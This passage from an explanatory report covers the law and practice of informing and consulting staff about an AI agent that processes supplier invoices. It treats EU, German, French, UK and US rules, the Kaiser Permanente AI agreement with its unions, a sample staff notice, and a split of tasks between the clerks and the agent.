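If the manager used a simple spreadsheet formula to count signatures per hour, the AI Act would probably not apply. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) criticise this gap in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, because software can put pressure on staff without meeting the Act's definition of AI. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, and a deployer with a borderline case should check the final version.

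The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the agent scores staff. If the agent's log shows that Joan signed invoice 212 at 10:43, that entry is her personal data. The company must tell her what it records, why, on what legal basis, how long it keeps the data and who receives it. This duty is already in force, and for an invoice agent that does no scoring, it requires a more detailed notice than anything in the AI Act.

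Scoring also brings in the GDPR right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. Adding a person at the end of the process does not always satisfy it. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a decision can be automated even if a human takes part, when that person has no real influence on the outcome. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of drivers' deactivations was merely symbolic. A manager who dismissed the lowest-ranked clerk without looking at her work would be in a similarly weak legal position. OnLabor also describes how the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo in 2021, partly because riders could not see how the scoring worked or challenge it.

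### The Quality Jobs Act

EU law may soon go further, but there is no text yet. The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to assign work to staff, monitor them or assess them. Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December 2026. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied in Brussels ahead of its publication, according to the building workers' federation EFBWW. On 5 December, the summary of the Commission's web page *Future of Work in Europe* still did not mention the act.

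EU legislation on algorithmic management seems likely. In December 2025, the European Parliament voted 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask for a proposal, according to its *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The Commission replied that it was committed to responding with a legislative act, pending consultation of employers and unions, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. That consultation ran until 28 September 2026. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws.

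Employers will have plenty of warning before any new EU law takes effect, because the Commission only proposes laws, which Parliament and the member states then negotiate. If the result is a directive, each country must also write it into national law, which can be slow. In 2024 the EU adopted its Platform Work Directive, which gives people who work through apps a right to information about automated systems and to human review of important decisions. The day before the deadline of 2 December 2026, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed the necessary laws, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

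### Germany: the works council can refuse monitoring

The AI Act lets countries keep or introduce rules that are more favourable to workers, and lets unions and employers agree on such rules, under Article 2(11) in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Germany already had them. Its Works Constitution Act allows staff to elect a works council in any workplace with at least five employees, and three of its sections matter for an AI agent:

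- Section 90 requires the employer to inform the council in good time about planned work processes, expressly including the use of AI. The two sides must discuss the plans early enough for the council's suggestions and objections to influence them. For the invoice agent, that should mean before the company signs the contract.
- Section 80 lets the council bring in an outside expert at the employer's cost. Normally the council has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the law has taken this for granted when the council must assess AI. The two sides still have to agree on the person and the fee.
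- Section 87 gives the council co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of staff. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair.

The courts read section 87 broadly, so a device counts as designed to monitor staff if it can do so, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court refused to make an exception for an ordinary Excel spreadsheet that recorded attendance. In July 2024 it held that a shop's headset system fell under section 87 because supervisors could listen in on staff, even though nobody recorded the conversations. By this standard, the employer needs the council's agreement for the invoice agent as soon as the agent logs who signed each payment and when, even if it doesn't score anyone.

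The Hamburg Labour Court reached a different result in January 2024. An employer had allowed staff to use ChatGPT in a web browser, through private accounts they set up themselves, and had issued guidelines for its use. The group's works council asked for an injunction, and the court refused. The employer could not see who used ChatGPT, when or for what, so the tool gave it no way to monitor staff. The guidelines concerned how staff did their work, and section 87 gives the council a say over rules on workplace conduct but not over such work instructions.

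The Hamburg ruling offers little support to a company with an invoice agent, because the agent runs on company accounts and the company holds the logs. The Hamburg employer might itself have lost if it had bought business accounts that let managers see how much each person used them.

An employer that informs the council late or incompletely under section 90 risks a fine of up to €10,000, which a large company could easily treat as a cost of the project. If the employer ignores section 87, however, the council can ask a court to stop it from using the system. Legally, the council can refuse only the monitoring, and management remains free to automate invoices. But auditors would object strongly to a payment system without a record of who approved what, so in practice the company has to negotiate. The council can use that leverage to raise workload or training, which section 87 may not cover.

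### France: consultation first, pilots included

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council, the *comité social et économique*, before they introduce new technology or staff monitoring. The council normally has one month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If it gives none in that time, its opinion counts as negative. Management can then go ahead even if the opinion is negative. The council can therefore delay the invoice agent for some weeks but cannot block it, even if the agent scores the clerks.

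French courts have become stricter about AI. In 2018 the country's highest civil court considered a Crédit Mutuel bank that was giving its advisers IBM's Watson software to help them deal with customers' emails. A staff health and safety committee had appointed an expert to study the project, but the court found that the effect on working conditions was too small to justify the appointment. The committee's rights then depended on a significant change in working conditions, whereas today's works councils can also rely on the introduction of new technology itself.

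On 14 February 2025, the Nanterre court suspended a company's AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council, and backed the order with a daily penalty. The company had presented the tools to the council but started a pilot before the consultation was over, describing it as an experiment. The judge found that staff were already using the tools, at least in part, so the company had begun to put its project into effect. Courts in Créteil in July 2025 and in Paris in September 2025 also sided with works councils that had demanded consultation on AI tools. The Paris case concerned the broadcaster France Télévisions.

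This affects the sensible advice to start small. If the invoice company were in Lyon and tried the agent on one group of suppliers, with real clerks and real payments, a court could treat the trial as the start of the roll-out. It would be much safer to run last year's invoices through the agent on a technician's computer, then use the results to inform the consultation.

### Britain and the United States: contracts and bargaining

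Britain has no general law that requires employers to tell staff about AI, but its data protection rules require them to give staff a notice about the agent's logs. Regulations from 2004 provide for consultation on substantial changes in work organisation, but only in organisations with at least 50 employees, and usually only after at least 2% of employees, and no fewer than 15, have asked for it. An employer that breaks the resulting duties can face a penalty of up to £75,000, but a tribunal cannot halt or delay the project.

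Redundancy law imposes a stronger duty. An employer that plans to make 20 or more people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must consult their representatives first. If it does not, a tribunal can award each affected employee up to 180 days' pay, double the limit before April 2026. The six clerks in accounts payable are too few to trigger this duty. They would get only the individual consultation that a fair dismissal normally requires, unless a recognised union had negotiated something better.

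In the US, federal law requires employers to bargain with a recognised union over wages, hours and working conditions. Employers and unions often disagree about whether a new technology falls under these subjects, and many contracts leave decisions about technology to management. Only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. For everyone else, federal law has no general requirement that employers give notice of an AI system.

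The news organisation Politico has a contract with the PEN Guild, the union that represents its journalists. The contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI that would materially affect the journalists' duties. It also required human oversight when AI assisted with newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published live AI summaries of the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate, and it later offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports with AI. The union took both to arbitration, and in November 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract.

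The case shows that a notice clause can work when it sets a number of days' notice and defines what triggers it. But the award came 15 months after the convention, too late for anyone to bargain over the summaries, and it binds only Politico and its union. A clerk elsewhere would need a similar clause in her own contract. She would probably also face a dispute over the word "materially", because an agent that starts with a tenth of the invoices may not seem to change anyone's job much until it handles the rest.

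State laws add some duties, mainly for AI that makes or influences decisions about people. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to notify employees when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. From 1 January 2027, new privacy regulations in California will require larger businesses to give notice if they automate important employment decisions with little or no human involvement. Neither rule would cover an agent that only pays suppliers. If the company used the agent's scores to choose which clerk to promote, the Illinois law would apply, and the California rules might too, depending on how much of the decision a manager made.

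### How far the duties should go

Employers' organisations such as BusinessEurope argue that the GDPR, the AI Act and existing rules on consultation and health and safety already cover the subject, and that more rules would mostly create paperwork. This argument has had some success. The European Parliament and Council accepted that the old literacy duty was a burden, particularly for smaller firms, and that complying with the AI Act was harder than expected. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required employers to give written notice at least 30 days before using automated systems for employment decisions. He objected that businesses would have to give notice even when using innocuous tools.

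A duty to inform and consult staff about every tool and update would be too broad. If employers had to announce every spelling checker, staff would soon stop reading the announcements, just as overseers stop reading routine approvals. A two-month consultation on every update would also be unworkable when a vendor changes the model each quarter. These objections count for much less against requiring a one-page notice about a system that takes on half of a department's work.

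Unions object mainly to the timing of the Article 26(7) notice. By the time it is due, the company has usually signed the contract, fixed the review screen and decided how many clerks it needs. The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed, and that collective bargaining should cover both its introduction and its design. They also point out that a system can comply with privacy law and still impose unreasonable targets. For example, the invoice company could fully describe its logs to the clerks and still demand a signature every 40 seconds.

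The unions can also show that algorithmic management is no longer confined to delivery apps. In an October 2026 EU survey cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, 42% of small and medium-sized companies said they used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses. industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, says unions are reporting automated dismissals and invasive surveillance, but it gives no figures on how common these are.

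The unions have the better argument on timing, and employers have a fair point about scope. A law could address both by requiring employers to give early notice of any system that takes over staff tasks or records what staff do, but to consult fully only on changes to jobs, workload or monitoring. An update that only improved how an agent reads handwriting would then need only a brief email. French and German law already come fairly close, since both require employers to speak to staff representatives while the plan can still change.

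### A notice for the invoice agent

No law prescribes a standard notice for an agent like this one. A company that wants to meet the stricter countries' requirements could send a first version before it signs the contract, even if some details are missing. It could then send a final version at least four weeks before the first trial with real invoices. It should send a new notice whenever the agent gains access to another system, starts recording new information about staff, or changes how many invoices each clerk must review. The notice does not replace any meetings or negotiations that the law or a contract requires.

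The version below assumes that the company has tried the agent on old invoices but has not yet bought it. The company would need the vendor to confirm several of the statements, especially those about access and the pause button. If the company later wanted to rank the clerks, the fourth row would become false, and the company would have to give them a new notice before it switched the ranking on. In Germany, it would also need the works council's agreement.

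| Part | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Where we are | We are considering an AI agent to process supplier invoices. We have not signed a contract. Please send us your views by 12 March. We will answer them in writing by 26 March, before we decide. A trial with 20 suppliers would start on 4 May at the earliest. |
| What it does | The agent reads each invoice, matches it with the order and the delivery record, charges a budget and queues a payment. A clerk must sign before money leaves the bank. In our test it got about 2% of invoices wrong, including duplicate bills and short deliveries. |
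| What it can touch | It can read the invoice mailbox, purchase orders and delivery records, and it can add payments to the queue. It cannot release a payment, change a supplier's bank details or open personnel files. |
| What it records about you | It records who signed or returned each invoice, and when. We need this for our accounts and to trace wrong payments. The finance manager and the auditors can see it, and we keep it for as long as tax law requires. We will not use it to score, rank or discipline anyone, or to set a working pace. You can ask for a copy of your data at any time. |
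| What changes for you | The agent would take over routine matching. Two of the six clerks retire next year, and we do not plan to replace them. Nobody else in the team will lose their job or basic pay because of the agent during the next two years. |
| Who answers for it | The finance manager answers for the agent's instructions, its permissions and the number of invoices you review. Her deputy answers when she is away. Both names and telephone numbers are on the review screen. |
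| How to stop it | Any clerk can press "Pause" on the review screen. This freezes the payment queue until the finance manager or her deputy has looked at the problem. You do not need permission, and we will not hold a pause against you if you had an honest reason for it. |
| How to object | Write to the finance manager, or ask your staff representative to do it for you. You will have an answer with reasons within ten working days. If you disagree with it, your representative can take the matter to the finance director. You can also complain to the data protection authority about how we use your data. |

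## Consulting staff before the agent is chosen

The invoice company's notice describes a particular agent, so by the time the clerks read it, management has probably already decided that an agent is the solution. Staff can have more influence if managers talk to them earlier, while everyone is still working out why suppliers wait so long to be paid. An early conversation also doesn't require a contract or a demonstration. But managers have to admit that they don't yet know what they want, which some will find hard.

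### What staff can still change at each stage

Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, describe four stages at which workers can have a say in a new technology: defining the problem, designing the technology and the work around it, training the workforce, and looking after people whose jobs change or disappear. Kochan, a labour relations researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the scheme with colleagues there. The questions to ask about the invoice agent differ at each stage.

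| Stage | What to ask the clerks | What management can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Where do invoices wait, and why? Which mistakes cost the most? | Everything, including whether to buy an agent |
| Design | Which invoices should stay with people? What must the review screen show? | The product, its permissions and the workload |
| Training | What would you need to practise before you could spot the agent's mistakes? | The content, the teachers and the paid time |
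| Transition | What could you lose in pay, hours or standing? Which other work would you want? | Retraining, vacancies and pay protection |

The wording of questions matters most while managers are still defining the problem. If the finance manager asks the clerks where invoices get stuck, they will tell her about the department heads' slow approvals, and she may find that she needs a reminder system before an agent. Asking which of three agents they prefer would only get her a comparison of the three.

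Some design decisions remain open after an employer buys a product. Kochan and colleagues point out that workers can influence how staff interact with a finished product, because the employer can build its own interface on top of it. By then, though, it is too late for staff to object to the choice of product.

Although transition comes last in the scheme, management should make its promise on jobs and pay before the first workshop so that the clerks can safely say which invoices an agent could handle.

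### 150 hours of talks at Kaiser Permanente

Kochan and colleagues apply the scheme to Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit US health insurer and provider with more than 240,000 employees. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them, including nurses and technicians. The company and its unions have had a formal partnership since 1997, and they sometimes negotiate over strategic questions that US law does not require employers to bargain over.

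Preparation took most of a year. In autumn 2024 Kochan presented the four stages to the union leaders, and in December he presented them to a joint committee of managers and unions. In February 2025 about 300 union leaders and 80 managers met to discuss the coming contract negotiations. Some participants in workshops on AI feared for their jobs, while others were already using AI at work or wanted to know how they could influence it.

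The two sides then assigned the topic of AI to a separate group of 17 union and 17 management representatives. The group met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time. Its members heard from Kaiser's vice president for AI, a psychologist who studies how AI affects people's sense of autonomy, and a surgeon who had helped introduce a surgical robot. They also read about other hospitals' experience with AI and automation.

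Two facilitators led the group through interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before they argue over who gets what. For example, two people who both want an orange may find that one wants the juice and the other the peel. At Kaiser, managers wanted to adopt tools quickly and union representatives wanted to catch bad tools early, and a good procedure could in principle do both.

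The group talked for more than 150 hours. If all 34 members attended throughout, that is about 5,100 person-hours, or five minutes for each employee the Alliance represents. A company with six clerks could do the equivalent in a few afternoons.

Kochan and colleagues watched the talks, so their account is unusually detailed, but they were not complete outsiders. Kochan had advised both sides beforehand, the scheme under discussion was partly his, and the company and unions could comment on a draft of the report. The researchers also sat in on private union meetings but not private management meetings, and they describe some of management's motives only tentatively.

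### When is early?

Union negotiators and managers agreed that workers should be involved early. For the negotiators, this meant from "inception", when people define the problem and compare ways to solve it. Several said existing agreements already required this. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning, which usually comes after the product has been chosen.

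The managers had practical reasons. Kaiser's regions and departments often buy technology separately, and some managers in the room did not know who made which decisions. One manager warned that a contractual promise to involve workers "at inception" would produce many grievances. Ideas and pilots start in so many places that the two sides would keep arguing about whether workers had been involved early enough.

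He was right that the word is too vague for a contract, but a contract can name a dated event instead. The invoice company could promise to consult the clerks before it invites a vendor to demonstrate an agent, approves a budget or tries an agent on real invoices. An auditor could check those dates in an afternoon.

The managers' preferred starting point also fits badly with advice from their own company. Daniel Yang, the vice president for AI, had told the group to define the problem before selecting a solution. If workers join only when implementation planning begins, other people have already defined the problem and selected the solution.

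Union negotiators also asked repeatedly for a list of the AI tools that Kaiser already used, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. The two sides argued about whether staff could override an AI system's recommendation. Managers noted that licensed clinicians are legally responsible for their decisions anyway, but the unions represent many people without a licence and wanted their judgement protected too.

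### What the two sides agreed

Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) provides for a ten-member task force to discuss AI projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. Unions and management each appoint five members, who are meant to include senior union leaders and executives with experience in technology. The task force receives information about planned systems, identifies training needs and makes recommendations. It can also discuss the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline.

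The agreement also gives a role to the more than 3,500 unit-based teams at Kaiser, in which frontline staff, managers and often doctors from the same department meet regularly to improve it. It calls for the teams to receive training in innovation, and for a company-wide database of their projects to include ideas as well as approved projects. A clinic that spends an hour a day retyping referrals could record the problem there, and a clinic in another state that had solved it could reply.

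The negotiators considered four simpler arrangements and dropped them all:

- They could have kept the existing procedures, but these did not reliably bring out workers' concerns early.
- Union representatives could have joined the existing technology committees. Managers objected that those committees handle financial and confidential matters and need specialist knowledge.
- An existing joint task force on costs could have added AI to its agenda, but it was already busy.
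- Regional partnership councils could have linked the local teams to the national task force, but the councils were overloaded and worked differently from region to region.

Because the last option was dropped, the agreement does not specify who will pass ideas between the 3,500 teams and the ten-person task force. Without someone to do that, the task force could easily spend its time on executives' projects while the teams' suggestions sit unused in the database.

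The agreement provides for information and consultation, but Kaiser makes the final decision. Employee input will be part of the "AI and technology lifecycle", which "may include" identifying the problem. Kaiser must tell the union about new AI for monitoring productivity or performance, but only "per local practice", and the union can pursue a dispute about this only through its local contract. Kaiser does not have to answer the task force's recommendations or give reasons for rejecting them.

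Union leaders described the agreement to members in stronger terms than its text uses. The Alliance of Health Care Unions' *Highlights of the 2026 Alliance-KP Agreement* (2026) lists guardrails against "unaccountable monitoring", a voice for frontline workers at every stage, and a joint commitment that AI would support workers and not replace them. The agreement itself contains no promise against replacement, but refers to an older agreement that protects employees against layoffs when technology changes. Kochan and colleagues, who admire the deal, acknowledge that its statement of shared values does not set clear, enforceable limits.

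### Strikes, and the AI terms since then

The negotiators finished the AI terms on 22 August 2025, but the wider contract expired on 30 September without a successor. The Alliance unions went on strike for five days in October. According to the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *The Alliance will not be divided! It’s time for a fair contract!*, management walked away from national bargaining on 15 December. Management blamed the unions in Kaiser Permanente's *Local bargaining tables are the most effective path to secure new contracts*, saying that more than 1,000 sessions had brought no real movement on economic issues since the contract expired and that the unions had violated the partnership agreement.

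On 21 January 2026 Kaiser Permanente moved all open issues to local negotiations, according to its *Know the facts about the shift to local bargaining* (2026). Five days later about 31,000 nurses and other health workers in California and Hawaii went on strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Health Staff Strike Over Unfair Labor Practice Claims* (2026). The strike lasted four weeks. The unions eventually accepted the pay rise of 21.5% over four years that Kaiser had first offered in October. By 16 April union members had ratified 52 separate contracts, according to *Alliance union agreements ratified*, a message to staff from two Kaiser executives (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026).

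These strikes were mainly about pay and the conduct of bargaining, so they do not show that the talks on AI failed. The AI terms stayed in place after the strikes, but the dispute badly damaged the partnership those terms depend on.

Accounts differ on which document contains the AI terms. Kochan and colleagues report that the parties added them to each local contract, but OFNHP (2026), a union of nurses and other health workers in the Alliance, told its members that the terms would go into a separate "Partnership Addendum." The union can file grievances over the pay and working conditions in its local contract, but AI terms in the addendum may not have the same protection.

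Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), an unsigned memorandum for unions in Oregon and Hawaii, sets 31 December 2026 as the end of the addendum's first term. Talks on how to rebuild the partnership are due to finish the same day, unless both sides extend them. If the two sides cannot agree on a new term, the addendum will last as long as the underlying partnership agreement, so it may be only as secure as the partnership.

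Putting the terms into practice has been slow, at least in public. The task force was due within 120 days of ratification. *We Have Ratified Our Kaiser Contracts* (2026), by UNAC/UHCP, the union that led the long strike, is dated 20 March, and Kaiser announced the last ratifications on 16 April, so the deadline fell between mid-July and mid-August. In July Kochan and colleagues still described the launch as a future task. In late September MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* reported that Kaiser was upgrading its project database. By early December neither side appeared to have announced a meeting of the task force.

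The Kaiser case shows that a very large employer and its unions can agree on a procedure for consulting staff about AI. It does not yet show whether the procedure leads to better tools or safer jobs. In an older staff survey, the Labor Management Partnership's *Workforce of the Future*, 82% of respondents thought it important for technology to support their unit's work, and 52% thought this difficult to achieve. People involved in unit-based teams saw less difficulty. This is weak evidence for the teams, because staff who join them may already be more confident with technology, and the partnership published the result on its own website.

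### Two other unions at Kaiser

Kaiser has had less success with unions outside the Alliance. It proposed an AI committee for its mental health and addiction staff in Northern California, similar to those it had negotiated with its partnership unions. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) rejected the proposal outright, according to *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation* (Sims and Smith, 2026), which gives management's side.

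The union is mainly concerned about other terms Kaiser wants in the contract, which it believes would allow the company to lay off therapists, outsource their work and replace them with AI. NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026) reports that the San Francisco Board of Supervisors unanimously asked Kaiser in September to withdraw these demands. A therapist who expects the company to replace her gains little from a colleague's seat on an advisory committee. The Alliance could accept an advisory seat partly because its members already had protection against layoffs.

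Monitoring has also caused problems. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers on Kaiser's advice lines criticised calls longer than 15 minutes and that AI systems had rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice. One nurse cut short a conversation with a woman who had just received a terminal diagnosis, because she feared for her monthly score. Kaiser denies using average call length to assess staff and says that people oversee its tools. It declined to share details of its internal systems, citing security.

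Seven interviews are too few to settle who is right about the scores. But a nurse can hardly comment on a system that rates her voice unless someone tells her what it measures and who sees the result.

### Employers without a union

Kochan and colleagues think employers without a union could adapt Kaiser's procedures, but they doubt staff input would have enough influence. They observe that companies often treat workers as "end users" and ask them to try a tool after others have decided what it is for and how work will be organized around it. A company may also invite ideas from everyone but lack managers willing to learn from them.

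An employer without a union could give its staff some influence by making commitments to them in advance. The invoice company could let the clerks elect two representatives by secret ballot, give them paid time to prepare, and promise in writing to sign no contract until it has answered them. It could also send its answers to the whole department, so that everyone there would know if it refused a request. This arrangement would be weaker than a union because the finance director could cancel it next year, but breaking a written promise in front of the whole department would be embarrassing.

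Elected representatives may also help colleagues to trust the result. MIT Sloan reports as a research finding that Kaiser's frontline workers were more receptive to AI when reassurance came from union representatives they knew. Kochan and colleagues report this only as an argument that union negotiators made and managers seemed to accept. The claim is plausible, but nobody at Kaiser tested it, and representatives who vouch for a poor system will lose their colleagues' trust.

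### An experiment in three German factories

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to study the effects of consultation more directly. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with workers in three German manufacturing firms. The researchers altered a simulated algorithmic management system in ways that affected both productivity and job quality.

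Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the system and agreed on a design that they believed kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs. This is encouraging because managers often assume they have to give up one to get the other.

However, the people who judged the compromise were the ones who had reached it, so they had a reason to think well of it. Three manufacturing firms are also a small sample, and Milanez calls for studies with more participants in other industries and countries. Krzywdzinski (2024) notes in *Between control and participation* that German law favours worker voice. The same discussion might go differently in a company where management can ignore the result.

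The invoice agent also differs from algorithmic management, which directs people. The agent takes over a task and leaves people to check its work. The experiment is most relevant if the agent's software also assigns invoices to clerks for checking and controls how fast the invoices arrive.

The method may be more useful to the invoice company than the result, because people can judge a working screen much better than a description of one. Joan and Peter could spend a morning trying two versions, one that shows the next invoice as soon as they sign and another that lets them choose the order. If the company hid a few known errors in both, it could compare the share they caught in each instead of relying on anyone's opinion of the compromise.

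### Choosing the people and the body

For the invoice agent, management should start with the six clerks, since it can talk to all of them. Management also needs someone from the warehouse, whose delivery records the agent will read, and someone from the supplier helpline. A department head should come to the early meetings to explain why approvals are slow. Staff should choose who speaks for them about jobs and monitoring.

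A new system often affects more than one union or department. Kaiser has a second federation of unions, the Coalition, whose members will use many of the same AI tools as the Alliance's members. The negotiators discussed whether to include it in the task force but did not decide. Similarly, if the invoice company's warehouse staff belong to a different union from the clerks, the company could easily reach an agreement with the clerks that makes extra work for the warehouse staff, who never saw it.

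Which group to consult depends on the size of the decision. A company with a works council or a recognised union has to consult it where the law or a contract requires. For day-to-day design, a working group of five or six people will usually do better than a large committee. Using an existing group saves time if it has room on its agenda and its members know the work.

Kaiser's negotiators modelled their task force on the joint task force on costs, which they considered a success. They attributed that success to regular, substantial meetings, senior members, a professional facilitator, a clear written purpose and adequate resources. Under Kaiser's March proposal, the company's yearly payment to the fund that supports its partnership with the Alliance unions would rise from $8 million to $11 million, or about $177 for each employee the unions represent. The fund pays for much more than work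 on AI.

The body also needs someone with the power to change the purchase. Few of the managers in Kaiser's AI group decided which technologies the company bought, and union members wondered who did. Some managers saw little value in the existing joint committees and did not want another one, but they did not say so openly. Kochan and colleagues believe this slowed the talks. If the finance manager thinks a working group will waste her time, she should say so at the first meeting, when the group can still agree on a narrower task or an end date.

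### Speed and confidentiality

Kaiser's managers raised speed more often than any other concern. They argued that slow decisions could harm patients and leave the company behind its competitors, and that busy union representatives would struggle to assess unfamiliar technology in time. The unions replied that early involvement saves time later because workers notice flaws before the company has paid for them. They gave examples of tools Kaiser had bought without asking staff, and of advice it had requested but not used.

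The unions' reply is plausible, but neither they nor the researchers measured how much time early involvement saved. An employer can still limit the time consultation takes. It can reserve full consultation for large changes, as Kaiser's task force does by concentrating on projects in at least two markets. It can also set a timetable. The invoice company could spend one week on the problem, two on the design and one on its answers, which is less time than most companies take to agree on a contract with a vendor.

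Confidentiality is a better reason to limit what staff see than to exclude them from the consultation. At the problem stage, the company has almost nothing to keep confidential, because the clerks already know where invoices get stuck. At the design stage, they need to know what the agent can read, what it records about them and how often it was wrong in tests. They don't need to know the price or the technical details of how the company protects its bank connection.

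Representatives who need sensitive information can sign a confidentiality agreement. German works council members already have a legal duty to protect business secrets. The vendor's contract may be a bigger obstacle, since it can bar the customer from sharing test results. The company should negotiate an exception for staff representatives before the tests begin, while the vendor is still trying to win the sale.

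Management sometimes keeps a plan to cut jobs secret. It may want to settle the details before rumours start, which is understandable for a week or two. But if it asks staff during that time to explain their work to the agent's designers, it is using their trust to prepare to dismiss them. Management should tell staff representatives about the plan, in confidence if necessary, before it asks for that help.

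### How management should answer

Consultation requires the employer to answer staff as well as meet them. The invoice company has promised to reply in writing by 26 March, before it decides. A good reply answers each point separately, says what will change, and gives a reason for every refusal. It also names the person who made the decision, so that the clerks know whom to challenge.

| The clerks' point | Management's answer |
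|---|---|
| The delay comes from department heads, so an agent won't fix it. | We agree. From 1 April they will have three days to approve a purchase. We will measure the delay again before we sign a contract. |
| Building firms' invoices are too irregular for the agent. | We agree for the trial. The clerks will keep them, and we will ask you again in July. |
| Nobody can check 400 invoices a day properly. | We don't know the right number yet. We will time careful checks during the trial and set a limit before the agent handles more suppliers. |
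| You should replace the two clerks who are retiring. | We disagree. We expect less routine matching, and we would rather spend the money on training the other four. We will reconsider if the trial shows that we need more people. |

The clerks may find the last answer as annoying as "We have noted your concerns", but they learn from it what evidence could change management's mind.

### Token consultation

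Consultation is token when staff give their views but have no real chance of changing the decision. This can happen even when managers mean well. A project manager may book the staff workshop for the week after the contract is signed because she has nothing to show until then. Or she may invite only the team leaders, because they are easy to reach, and tell the board she has consulted the department.

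Survey figures can overstate how common consultation is. In an OECD survey of employers, 63% of firms said they consulted, but mostly with managers. A company that asked its team leaders but none of its clerks could truthfully say it had consulted.

An auditor, a union official or a journalist could look for these signs:

- **The dates are in the wrong order.** The company signed the contract, approved the budget or announced the savings before it first asked staff.
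- **There was only one option.** The consultation paper offered no alternative product and no possibility of keeping the present system.
- **The wrong people attended.** The attendance list contains mostly managers, or staff whom managers picked, and nobody who could change the purchase.
- **Staff had too little to go on.** They received the documents the day before the meeting, or nobody told them how often the agent was wrong in tests.
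- **There is no written answer.** The file contains the clerks' comments but no reasons for rejecting them, or the reasons are dated after the decision.
- **Only trivial things changed.** The plans from before and after the consultation differ in the colour of a button but have the same workload, permissions and job cuts.

None of these signs is conclusive, except perhaps a contract signed before the employer consulted staff. A plan may stay the same because the staff liked it. An employer can also fake evidence of consultation, for instance by putting an absurd target in the first draft and withdrawing it at the clerks' request. If the auditor asked three of the clerks, without a manager present, what they had advised and what became of it, their answers would be harder to fake.

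## Dividing tasks, review and responsibility between staff and agent

Once the invoice company has answered the clerks' points, it has to divide the work between the clerks and the agent task by task, because accounts payable consists of many small tasks and a mistake costs far more in some than in others. The company also has to decide how many of the agent's payments people will actually check, and who is responsible for the rest.

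### A task list drawn up with the clerks

The clerks and the finance manager could list the department's tasks in an afternoon or two. They should work from real invoices, because job descriptions tend to leave out the phone calls and favours that keep a department running. One clerk goes through a day's invoices while a colleague writes down every step. For each task, they then discuss how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone would notice it in time and whether the company could undo it. Someone can correct a wrong budget code at the end of the month, but money paid into a fraudster's account has usually gone by the time the real supplier complains.

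| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice and find the order and delivery record | Agent alone | No money moves, and later checks can expose a misreading |
| Charge the cost to a budget | Agent alone | Easy to correct |
| Put the payment in the queue | Agent alone | A queued payment can still be stopped |
| Ask the warehouse about missing boxes | Agent drafts the message, a clerk sends it | The warehouse wants to know whom to ring back |
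| Hold back part of a payment | Agent proposes it, a clerk approves it | The supplier may stop delivering |
| Release the payment | A clerk, after checking it | Money is hard to recover |
| Handle building firms' invoices | Staff | The clerks consider them too irregular, and management agreed for the trial |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Staff, after ringing a number already on file | Fraudsters often try this |

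The company should withhold the access the agent would need for tasks that stay with staff, as well as telling it not to do them. It should also date the task list and review it after each major update of the model. Tasks can move in either direction. If a new version handles 200 old building invoices correctly, the clerks might let it try live ones. If it starts confusing currencies, they could take back foreign invoices.

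### What workers want to hand over

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. The workers rated how much they wanted an AI agent to automate tasks from their own jobs, after thinking about possible job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. They also chose a level of human involvement on a five-point scale. At H1 the agent does the whole task, at H3 the person and the agent are equal partners, and at H5 the task depends on a person throughout. AI experts separately judged what agents could do.

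According to Stanford (2025), workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, mainly repetitive, low-value ones, and 69.4% welcomed it because it would free time for more valuable work. However, 45% doubted AI's accuracy and reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs and 16% mentioned a lack of human oversight. Workers generally preferred more human involvement than the experts considered necessary, and many wanted an equal partnership with the agent.

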